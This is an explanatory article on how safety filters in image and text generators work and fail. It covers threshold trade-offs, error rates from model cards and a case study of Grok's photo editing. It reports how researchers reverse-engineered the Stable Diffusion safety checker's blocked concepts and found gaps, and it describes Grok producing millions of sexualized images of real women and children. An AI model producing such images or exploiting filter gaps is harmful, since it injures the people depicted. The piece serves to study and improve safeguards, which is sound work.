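# Failures of safety filters in deployed image and text generators and how such failures are classified

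## What safety filters do and what counts as a failure

Safety filters are the rules, instructions and classifiers that companies use to stop image and text generators from producing or showing prohibited content, such as sexual images of real people, sexual images of children and hateful text. Generators open to the public usually have several filters, all of which make mistakes, sometimes letting prohibited content through and sometimes blocking harmless content. The press and the public also describe some incidents as filter failures even though every filter worked as designed.

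### From a request to an image or a text

The user of an image generator types a description and sometimes uploads a photo. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the description, until a picture remains. If there is a photo, the model changes what the description mentions and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. A text generator adds one word or word fragment at a time, each based on all the text before it. That text usually includes a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally cannot see.

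Image and text generators have been merging. In March 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built image generation into its chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists photorealistic output and the transformation of user-supplied images among the new abilities. The second ability matters most to people who are pictured without their consent.

A company can apply safety measures both before and after a user makes a request. Beforehand, it can remove abusive images from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. It can then check each request and the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a 2026 image generator, describes these checks in order. A language model first compares the request with company policy and refuses if the two conflict. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then checks the text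 and any uploaded image. Both models are prompt filters, meaning they act before generation. The monitor also checks the finished image and can withhold it, so it is also an output classifier, a model that scores a result and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. Text generators have similar checks. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a text classifier that judges content by reasoning from a written policy, whereas older classifiers learn from thousands of labeled examples.

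Companies can also intervene after the user has the image, which is too late to stop that image but may prevent many more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, names most of the measures above as possible safeguards and adds usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a way to report bad output and have the company act on it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, recommends banning accounts that produce or try to produce abuse material.

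All of these measures depend on the company keeping control of the system. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot control which filters stay on.

### Missed cases and wrongful blocks

A missed case, or false negative, is prohibited content that a filter lets through. A wrongful block, or false positive, is permitted content that a filter stops. A classifier gives content a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the content. Lowering this threshold reduces missed cases but increases wrongful blocks. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US government's standards institute, states that no practical automated classifier will have zero error.

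Companies find it awkward to choose how strict a filter should be, because wrongful blocks produce far more complaints than missed requests, but the missed requests may do far more harm. Suppose a generator receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them for prohibited content. A filter that misses 1 percent of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the legitimate ones will let through 10 prohibited requests and block 9,990 legitimate ones.

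OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o image generator, run on conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards, show the same trade-off. With only the blocks on prompts and outputs in place, 4.5 percent of the tests ended in prohibited output. Adding the chat model's refusals lowered that to 2.9 percent but raised the share of permitted requests the system refused from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

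Published figures often cover only one kind of failure, either missed violations or wrongful blocks. OpenAI tested the two Images 2.5 models with prompts it wrote to draw out violating images. In the sexual category, out of every thousand prompts to the larger model, about 104 produced a harmless picture, 891 were blocked and 5 produced a violating image that would have reached the user. Across all categories, the rate of missed violations was 1.09 percent for the larger model and 1.41 percent for the smaller. OpenAI warns that the prompts were deliberately hard and do not reflect ordinary traffic, so multiplying these rates by the number of users would not give a count of victims. Since every prompt aimed at a violation, the test did not measure wrongful blocks, and a filter that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

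Some vendors sell classifiers without providing error rates. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that teams who don't know how often a detector misses AI-generated abuse material set their thresholds wrongly and, in the worst cases, abandon the tool.

### The images at issue

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses the term for both real and synthetic images. Usage varies, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counts threats to make or share such images for money as part of the same abuse.

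The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of the U.S. Congress (2025) treats a person as identifiable if an image shows their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark. A generated image counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. Under the Act, agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

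Non-consensual imagery is defined by the lack of consent, but as NIST points out, an image does not normally show whether the person in it agreed. A filter therefore has to look for something that tends to accompany such imagery, such as nudity or a request to undress the person in an uploaded photo. This causes some errors however good the classifier is. Blocking all nudity also blocks images of consenting adults, while a filter that checks only for nudity will pass degrading images in which everybody is dressed.

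Child sexual abuse material means sexual images of minors, and in many countries the term includes generated ones. Consent is irrelevant, which makes the rule simpler, but the filter must judge age. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) distinguishes fully synthetic images from altered photos of real children. It explains that synthetic material can still have real victims, because the training data may contain images of actual abuse or the result may resemble an identifiable child. An intimate image of a minor made with AI counts as both child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery. OpenAI's guide separates two ways of finding this material. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known images, while classifiers are meant to detect images that are not on any list. A newly generated picture is on no list, so detecting it at the moment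 of creation depends on the classifier.

Nudification is the editing of a photo of a clothed person so that the person appears nude or nearly nude. The model generates a made-up body, based on what it has learned from other pictures, and joins it to a recognizable face. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of communities that trade such images, reports that earlier face-swapping tools required considerable technical skill and that diffusion models greatly expanded the scope and scale of the practice.

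### Providers and platforms

The provider develops and offers the generator, and is responsible for controls such as a prompt filter. The platform is the service where people share the generator's output, and is responsible for controls such as a takedown button. NIST similarly distinguishes the creation of synthetic content from its publication, with different companies able to act at each stage.

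Legal duties follow the same split. The U.S. Congress gave platforms 48 hours to remove a non-consensual intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025), the platforms covered by the Act include websites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. The EU's 2026 amendment applies to the provider that puts a generator on the market. One company may be both platform and provider, in which case it cannot blame another company for creating or spreading an image.

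### Four situations behind one phrase

Whether a filter has failed depends on the standard it is held to, which the provider initially sets. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written by OpenAI's head of model behavior when the company released image generation in GPT-4o, describes a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. An image that the filter should have blocked under the old policy could be allowed under the new one, even if the model stayed the same.

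Sometimes no rule covers the content. For example, a man might upload a photo of his former girlfriend and ask the generator to make her look heavily pregnant so that he can send it to her family. The picture would contain no nudity or violence. If the provider has no rule against such edits, the filters have nothing to enforce, and a more accurate classifier would not help.

SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes how a Guardian reporter gave chatbots an AI-generated image of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the garment. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of xAI (later renamed SpaceXAI), both complied. Grok's image editing had caused a much larger scandal months earlier. Both chatbots refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's stated reason was that a hijab is a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. The companies probably had no rule against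 removing a hijab, but this is inferred from how the products behaved, because the companies declined to comment. The European Union's ban on non-consensual intimate material has the same gap, since it covers sexual activity and a list of intimate body parts that does not include hair.

In other cases, a rule exists but the filter fails to enforce it. For example, a user uploads a beach photo of a neighbor and asks the generator to remove the swimsuit, which the provider explicitly forbids. The prompt filter classifies the request as an ordinary change of clothes, the output classifier scores the image 0.66, below the blocking threshold of 0.70, and the user receives the image. This is a missed case in the strict sense. The provider can retrain the classifier or lower the threshold, but a lower threshold will also block more acceptable images.

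A filter may also work well at one entry point and be missing from another. Most generators have several entry points, such as a chat app, a website, an interface for outside programmers, or an edit button inside a social network. Suppose the chat app refuses to undress the neighbor, but the edit button sends the same photo to the same model without the check. The cause is that someone connected the button to the model without the filter the company already had, not that a classifier made a mistake. One entry point can also be stricter than another. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complained that the programming interface blocked image requests that ChatGPT accepted, though this is one user's account.

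Finally, a filter or a correction can spoil legitimate output. If a nurse asks for a drawing of a breast self-examination for a clinic leaflet, the output classifier may detect nudity and withhold it. A correction can also distort a picture without blocking it. For example, a standing instruction to vary the people shown, added to counter a bias in the training data, can change who appears in a scene from a particular historical event. These failures don't expose anyone's body, and they usually do less harm. They still matter for judging the other three kinds of failure, because a company can easily reduce the number of harmful outputs it misses by blocking more legitimate ones if nobody counts those.

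Real incidents mix these situations. A provider may begin without a rule, write one after a public outcry, and then enforce it in the app but not on the website. Whether "the filter" failed depends on the stage of the incident.

### Three ways to classify a failure

Even when the cause of a failure is known, people disagree about which of three ways to classify it. Some see it as a limit of the technology, because every classifier makes errors, an image doesn't show whether its subject consented, and some prohibited output will get through however careful the company is. Others see it as a product defect, like faulty brakes in a car, and ask whether the maker could have designed the product more safely. In product liability law, a design defect is a fault in how a product was planned, present in every unit sold. Still others see it as a breach of law, and ask whether a statute or regulation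 prohibited what the company did or required what it failed to do. All three classifications can apply to the same image.

The label determines who must repair the failure, who pays and who may sue. If everyone accepts that the picture of the neighbor in the beach photo got through because of a limit of the technology, researchers and the provider are left to fix the problem in a later release, and she bears the loss. If a court finds a design defect, the provider may owe her damages, and she can bring the claim without waiting for a regulator. Public authorities often handle breaches of law. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform's duty to remove images, and a court must order anyone it convicts of publishing one to pay restitution. The EU amendment targets providers and does not affect any remedies individuals have under national law.

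The boundaries between the labels are less firm than they sound, as the EU rule shows. The rule took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A general-purpose generator falls under the ban if intimate or abusive images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. So a provider accused of breaking the law can answer that no available filter would have done better, and a regulator then has to find out whether that is true.

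## How the layers of filtering work and where each one errs

A regulator applying the EU ban may have to determine whether any available filter would have stopped a given image. That depends on what a filter can infer from the data it receives. In the earlier example, a man uploads a beach photo of his neighbor and asks a generator to remove her swimsuit. A large provider may have seven safeguards against such a request: filtered training data, a system prompt, a prompt filter, a check on the uploaded photo, the model's own refusal, an output classifier, and account monitoring. The order varies, one model sometimes serves as two or three of the safeguards, and some providers leave safeguards out. None of them receives the most important fact, that the neighbor never agreed.

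### Before the user types anything

Developers filter training data long before anyone sends the model a request. They start with a collection of captioned pictures, which may number in the billions. A classifier scores each picture, the developer removes those above a threshold, and the model learns from the rest. OpenAI used safety classifiers on the data for ChatGPT Images 2.5 to "help prevent or reduce" harmful content, including sexual content involving minors. Realistically, filtering can only reduce such content. If a billion pictures include 100,000 abusive ones and the classifier catches 99 percent of them, 1,000 stay in the collection.

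Filtering training data with even a perfect classifier would not stop a model from generating nudity, because the classifier judges pictures one at a time, while the model combines what it has learned from many. Beach photos, anatomy drawings and classical paintings contain enough information for it to produce a nude body. Removing every unclothed figure from the data would also make the model worse at medical illustrations, such as those a nurse might need for a clinic leaflet.

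The system prompt is also in place before the request arrives. The chat model computes its reply from the system prompt and the user's message together, with no separate score or threshold, so an instruction such as "do not undress real people" makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one. An operator can change the system prompt for all users in minutes without retraining the model, though a badly worded change spreads just as fast. The instructions are general and contain nothing about this photo or this neighbor, so the model still has to decide whether, for example, swapping a winter coat for a summer dress counts as undressing.

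### The words and the photo

The simplest prompt filter checks a request against a list of blocked words. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends blocking keywords and web addresses associated with child sexual abuse material, where the terms can be specific enough for a list to work. "Remove the swimsuit" contains no such term, and a shop might send the same words with a photo of a towel display. A trained classifier does better because it scores the whole sentence, and a language model can also apply a written policy. Each of these filters either passes the request on or refuses it, and none can determine from the text alone whether the photo shows a neighbor or a towel display.

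The check on the uploaded photo supplies some of what is missing. It often begins with hash matching, which compares fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the file. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes matching uploads against images flagged by the company's child safety team and a library vetted by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection tools. OpenAI also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads.

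The documentation for Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a commercial product also built with Thorn, explains how such a classifier works. The software first converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and deletes the original. It then uses only these numbers to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each class, such as "abuse material" and "not abuse material", and the scores add up to 1. The customer decides what score is high enough to act on.

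The beach photo correctly passes both tests because nothing is wrong with the photo itself. The violation appears only when the photo is combined with the prompt, so OpenAI analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together to look for malicious edits.

A filter that analyzes a photo and a written request together still cannot determine consent. If a user uploads a photo of a neighbor and asks the generator to undress her, the filter computes exactly what it would if the neighbor had uploaded the same photo and sentence herself. The provider therefore has to choose a rule. Refusing every request to undress a real person protects the neighbor but also turns away the occasional adult who wants such a picture of herself, a tradeoff most people would accept.

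Age leaves visible traces, so a model trained on pictures of people whose ages are known can estimate the age of a new face, but a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may look the same. Suppose the estimates are typically off by three years in either direction. A provider that treats everyone with an estimate under 18 as a minor will take many 16-year-olds for adults. If it raises the cutoff to 25, it will rarely make that mistake, but it will treat a large share of people in their early twenties as minors. A generated person has no true age, so a rule for fully synthetic images has to depend on how old the figure looks.

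### The model's refusal

If the request gets this far, the model itself may still refuse it. Developers train this behavior in two steps, both listed in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the model card for one of Google's image generators. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with the desired answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or other models rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. When the chat model in ChatGPT refuses, it replies in text and sends nothing to the image generator.

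When a model decides whether to refuse, it has more information than a text filter because it processes the system prompt, the photo and the whole conversation. It can consider a claim that the woman in the photo has agreed, but it cannot verify that claim. Refusals are also hard to adjust because they have no threshold that an engineer could move from 0.70 to 0.65. The developer has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, then test what has changed.

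In the GPT-4o tests, adding the model's refusals more than doubled the share of permitted requests that the system turned away. OpenAI (2025) built those tests from thousands of conversations with testers in its own network and at the data company Scale AI. The testers were looking for weaknesses, so even their permitted requests were probably closer to breaking the rules than most people's, and ordinary users presumably met fewer refusals.

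### The finished image

Unlike the earlier filters, the output classifier checks the generated image, so it can catch content that no check on the prompt could. For example, a user may ask for "a swimmer at dawn" and the model may produce a nude swimmer.

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator released in 2022, shows the computation in a simple form. It relied on CLIP, a model that converts both pictures and phrases into embeddings of the same length, so that a photo of a dog lands close to the phrase "a dog". The checker stored the embeddings of a set of unwanted concepts. For each finished image it computed the cosine similarity between the image's embedding *u* and each stored concept *c*:

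cos(*u*, *c*) = (*u* · *c*) / (|*u*| |*c*|)

The similarity between an image embedding and a concept embedding is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their vector lengths. It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With embeddings of only two numbers, an image at (3, 4) and a concept at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The checker blocked the image if its similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold.

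The developers published the concepts as numbers, without the phrases behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Javier Rando and colleagues worked out what the numbers stood for. They found 17 sexual concepts and three more for young children. The checker became stricter whenever an image resembled one of those three. No concept covered violence or gore, so a picture of a mutilated body passed. None represented identity either, so the checker treated a nude of an invented person the same as a nude of a real one. Users could learn little of this from the documentation. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group that shared the tool, gives its purpose as identifying "NSFW" images and marks many fields "More information needed".

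Newer systems have replaced the fixed list. OpenAI trained the monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.5 to reason about the intent of a prompt and about the company's policies, which widens the range of content it can cover. It still relies on the prompt and the pixels, and borderline cases remain hard to classify. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user from the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that Google's image generator had been blocking neutral product pictures for weeks. This is one customer's account, but it describes the kind of error to expect from a filter that treats bare skin as a sign of sexual content.

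### The account behind the request

Account monitoring looks at a series of requests, while the other safeguards look at one at a time. It uses flags from earlier filters, reports from users, and identifiers that tie requests to a person. Software searches these records for patterns, and human reviewers look at the serious cases. The user may then be warned, suspended or reported to the authorities. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a ChatGPT user who looks for child abuse material will now get a warning and an offer of help, lose the conversation, and lose access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

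Monitoring gets harder when a second company stands between the provider and the user. If a startup builds a photo app on OpenAI's generator, requests from thousands of people reach OpenAI through the startup's one account. OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable, scrambled identifier for each end user, which lets it trace abuse to one person and makes it less likely to cut off the whole app.

A request that every filter missed raises no flag, so the record may show no violations even after a dozen such images. Once a man has downloaded a picture of his neighbor, the provider can't tell whether he deletes it or sends it to her employer.

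### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a generator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 (1 percent) are for prohibited content. The filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It then stops 9,500 prohibited requests and lets 500 through, but it also blocks 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate requests. About 49 percent of its 19,400 blocks are correct.

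So a filter that sounds highly accurate is wrong about half the time when it blocks something. Legitimate requests outnumber prohibited ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on legitimate requests produces about as many blocks as a high success rate on prohibited ones. The share of correct blocks falls as prohibited requests become rarer. If only 1,000 of the million requests were prohibited, fewer than 9 percent of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

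The table repeats the first example with a higher and a lower threshold. The catch rates are invented, but the direction of the change is the same for any classifier.

| Threshold | Prohibited requests caught | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Prohibited requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 990 | 89% |
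| Original | 95% | 1% | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Lower | 99% | 5% | 100 | 49,500 | 17% |

As the threshold is lowered, the filter blocks more legitimate requests for each additional prohibited one it stops. Going from the higher threshold to the original one stops 1,500 more prohibited requests and blocks 8,910 more legitimate ones, or about six for each prohibited request stopped. Lowering it again stops another 400 and blocks 39,600 more legitimate ones, or 99 for each. A company might well accept 99 wrongful blocks to prevent one sexual image of a child but not to prevent one bloody cartoon, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each kind of content.

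Human reviewers could in principle correct the wrong blocks. At one minute per block, reviewing the 19,400 blocks per million requests at the original threshold would take about 40 people an eight-hour day. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week. OpenAI advises developers to have people review the signals with high confidence or high severity.

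Running several filters in sequence helps, though less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Suppose the prompt filter and the output classifier each catch 80 percent of prohibited requests. If their errors are unrelated, the prompt filter misses 2,000 of 10,000 prohibited requests, and the output classifier misses 400 of those. But their errors are often related, because the same ambiguous cases are hard for both and neither has information about consent. If the output classifier catches only 30 percent of what the prompt filter missed, 1,400 get through. Wrongful blocks also add up, so two filters that each stop 1 percent of legitimate requests can together stop almost 2 percent.

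### Error rates for image generators

Figures are scarce, and the most detailed ones here come from OpenAI's September 2026 card for Images 2.5. They describe the preceding version, since OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page. OpenAI ran a fixed set of difficult prompts through the complete system and used automated labels to sort the results. The table gives the share of prompts that ended in a violating image no safeguard would have blocked.

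| Kind of content | Images 2.5, larger model | Images 2.5, smaller model | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
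| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The new models appear to let through fewer violating images than Images 2.0, but OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. The test was probably too small to show a significant difference. The card does not give the number of prompts, but the smallest set that fits all the sexual-content percentages has 193. In a set of that size, one prompt would have produced a violating image with the larger model, two with the smaller model and four with Images 2.0. The smallest set that fits the extremism percentages has 39 prompts. A system that missed 5 percent of such prompts would still have about a one in seven chance of missing none of the 39.

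The failure rate also depends on which prompts are counted. With the larger model, 1.09 percent of all prompts got a violating image past the safeguards, but 77 percent of prompts produced harmless pictures that the filters had no reason to stop. Among the remaining prompts, the rate was about 1 in 21 overall, about 1 in 170 for sexual content, and more than 1 in 5 for wrongdoing. The true rates may be higher, because some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures if the system had let them run. On these figures, OpenAI's filters are far better at stopping nudity than at stopping pictures connected with crime.

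The card omits data on wrongful blocks and ordinary traffic. It also has no breakdown by layer, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompt filter or the monitor does most of the blocking. It gives no separate figures for sexual images of minors, although OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories around minors. It also gives none for non-consensual images of real people. It groups "compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire under "Other", so readers can't tell how often the system would produce fake nudes of private individuals.

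Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's June 2026 card names the kinds of safety test the company ran, lists its prohibited content and mitigations, and refers readers to the underlying language model's card for more. It gives no safety error rate, though it does include a score for editing a picture from a doodle, with a margin of error of seven points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) follow the same pattern.

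The safety results Google does publish are comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* rates that generator as similar to or better than Imagen 3 in tests for violence, hate and explicit sexual content. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a general model, gives automated safety scores as percentage increases or decreases. Such figures can show whether a product is getting safer between releases, but not how safe it is, because they lack a starting level. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the model underlying Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, adds that staff manually reviewed the cases behind drops in safety scores and found them overwhelmingly to be false positives or not egregious. That is reassuring if true, but readers have to rely on Google's judgment of what counts as egregious.

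### Error rates for classifiers sold or shared separately

The makers of classifiers for new child sexual abuse material were even less open until recently. Fewer than five such classifiers are commercially available, according to Tech Policy Press. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a new image classifier, which it offers free to vetted organizations.

In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America reports that this made each flag about twice as likely to be correct. The same number of true finds among 52 flags instead of 100 makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. Reviewers would have about half as many images to check, but the classifier would still miss about as many abusive images as the existing tool.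 Early results from two partner companies measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures how often a flag is right. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations of children, which measures how much it catches.

The card's most troubling figures show that the main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). It therefore missed almost 39 percent of the images of Black children, against 10 to 16 percent for the others. If the test images resemble real ones, a filter with a single threshold would give Black children much weaker protection. Rodriguez and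 colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, which an average over all children would have hidden. The praise is reasonable, since other developers release no such cards and their classifiers may be no better.

For text, OpenAI offers a free classifier that outside developers can use to screen the inputs or outputs of their own products. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the classifier's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of prohibited texts that the classifier catches. Engineers draw the curve by plotting precision against recall at each threshold for flagging a text. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about as much as the share of prohibited texts in the test set. A score of 0.6 would therefore be excellent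 if 1 text in 100 is prohibited but poor if half of them are.

The classifier scores 0.950 on sexual text, 0.872 on sexual text involving minors, 0.790 on hate, 0.711 on hateful threats, 0.673 on instructions for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment. These scores are hard to compare because the document doesn't give the share of prohibited texts in each category. Each score also covers every possible threshold, so a developer who uses the classifier's built-in yes-or-no flags can't tell from it how many threats they will miss or how many harmless messages they will stop. OpenAI issued the document in June 2026, but the tests date from September 2024 and OpenAI has not rerun them on newer datasets.

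The same document explains that a text classifier may learn to treat the name of an ethnic group as a sign of hate, because such names often appear in hateful sentences in the training data. OpenAI generated sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap sometimes with a group and sometimes with an object, such as a black blanket, to teach the model the difference. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier version's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

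This classifier leaves large gaps when developers use it as their only filter for uploaded photos. It scores images for adult sexual content, violence and self-harm, which make up only 6 of its 13 categories. It checks for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors only in text. OpenAI tells developers that the tool is no substitute for dedicated detection of child abuse material.

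## Grok's image editing: the failure, its scale and the repairs

The chatbot Grok nominally had several of the safeguards described above when, in late December 2025, huge numbers of people on the social network X began asking it to undress women and children in photos. Its developer, xAI, told Canada's privacy regulator that it ran classifiers on prompts and finished images, including checks for keywords such as "child", and compared files with lists of known abuse images. Its usage policy prohibited showing people "in a pornographic manner". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest dated account of the case, although much of it rests on what xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs X, told the investigators.

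### How photo editing reached X

Grok has a standalone app and website, a chat window inside X, and an account, @Grok, that anyone on X can tag in a public thread. Results from the app, the website and the chat window stay private unless the user shares them, but @Grok posts its results as public replies, where the person in the photo, her friends and her employer can see them.

In March 2025 xAI let the @Grok account make images from text, and about a month later it added photo editing. In July it switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which preserved faces better during edits. This helps with ordinary edits but also makes victims easier to recognize. xAI added a "spicy" mode in August. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit, describes it as a mode for adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. Adarsh's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature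 lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* (2025) describes it as a paid feature of the video generator.

xAI wanted Grok to produce some sexual content. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, later said that Grok's adult setting should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. The limit to imaginary people is hard to enforce for pictures made only from text, since an invented face may resemble somebody, but much easier for edited photos, since the people in them are nearly always real. xAI could have set a far stricter rule for edits than for invented scenes from the start.

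xAI had been loosening its internal rules on sexual material, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The investigation drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The company had originally told several teams to skip such material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By summer 2025, managers were telling at least one person who worked on the image generator that labeling AI nudes was fine. That person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

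The reporters also obtained the system prompt for Ani, a companion character in Grok. One line described the model as "always a little horny" and not shy about imitating Literotica, a site for erotic stories. The prompt governed conversation and doesn't explain the photo edits, but it gives an idea of how xAI was writing its rules on adult content at the time.

For most of 2025 xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, and X also had safety staff, so the figure leaves out some of the people who might have stopped the images. X's staff repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but they had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X's filters also helped little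 because they relied mainly on hash matching, which misses newly edited photos.

xAI had also assessed the privacy risks in writing. The assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail, but it rated the occasional sexualized deepfake as a "low" risk, and one of its remedies was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in. It did not examine @Grok separately, because xAI regarded the account as just another way to reach existing functions. That is true of the software, but only @Grok published its output automatically.

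### The surge

On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website, which made the edit. The public replies came from @Grok, which had been able to edit photos since the spring, although news accounts often treat the button as the start of the scandal. A June post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

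The volume of images jumped at the end of December. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. They date the jump to Musk's posts on December 31, when he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. The new button may also have contributed.

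In a typical case, a woman posted an ordinary photo, a stranger replied asking @Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and the result appeared in the same thread. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, found cases in which teenage girls posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked for sexual or degrading versions, which @Grok supplied. Some requests were more cruel than sexual. Indicator reported that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had shot in Minneapolis. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported that by January 6 the chatbot faced a backlash from governments around the world.

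### Counting the images

Estimates of the number of sexualized images range from hundreds an hour to three million in eleven days. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the first widely quoted figure, from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Conger and colleagues made their own estimate and described another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Bouchaud analyzed a sample but did not use it to estimate a total, and the news agency Reuters counted requests over a ten-minute period.

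| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Images posted by @Grok | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | 525,000 images from January 1–7, scaled up to 4.4 million | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
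| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Random sample of 20,000, scaled up to 4.6 million | People of any sex or age in a sexual position, in revealing clothing (including swimwear) or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | 20,000 images, not scaled up | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
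| Reuters | 10 minutes, January 2 | Requests to Grok | Attempts to put women in bikinis | 102 |

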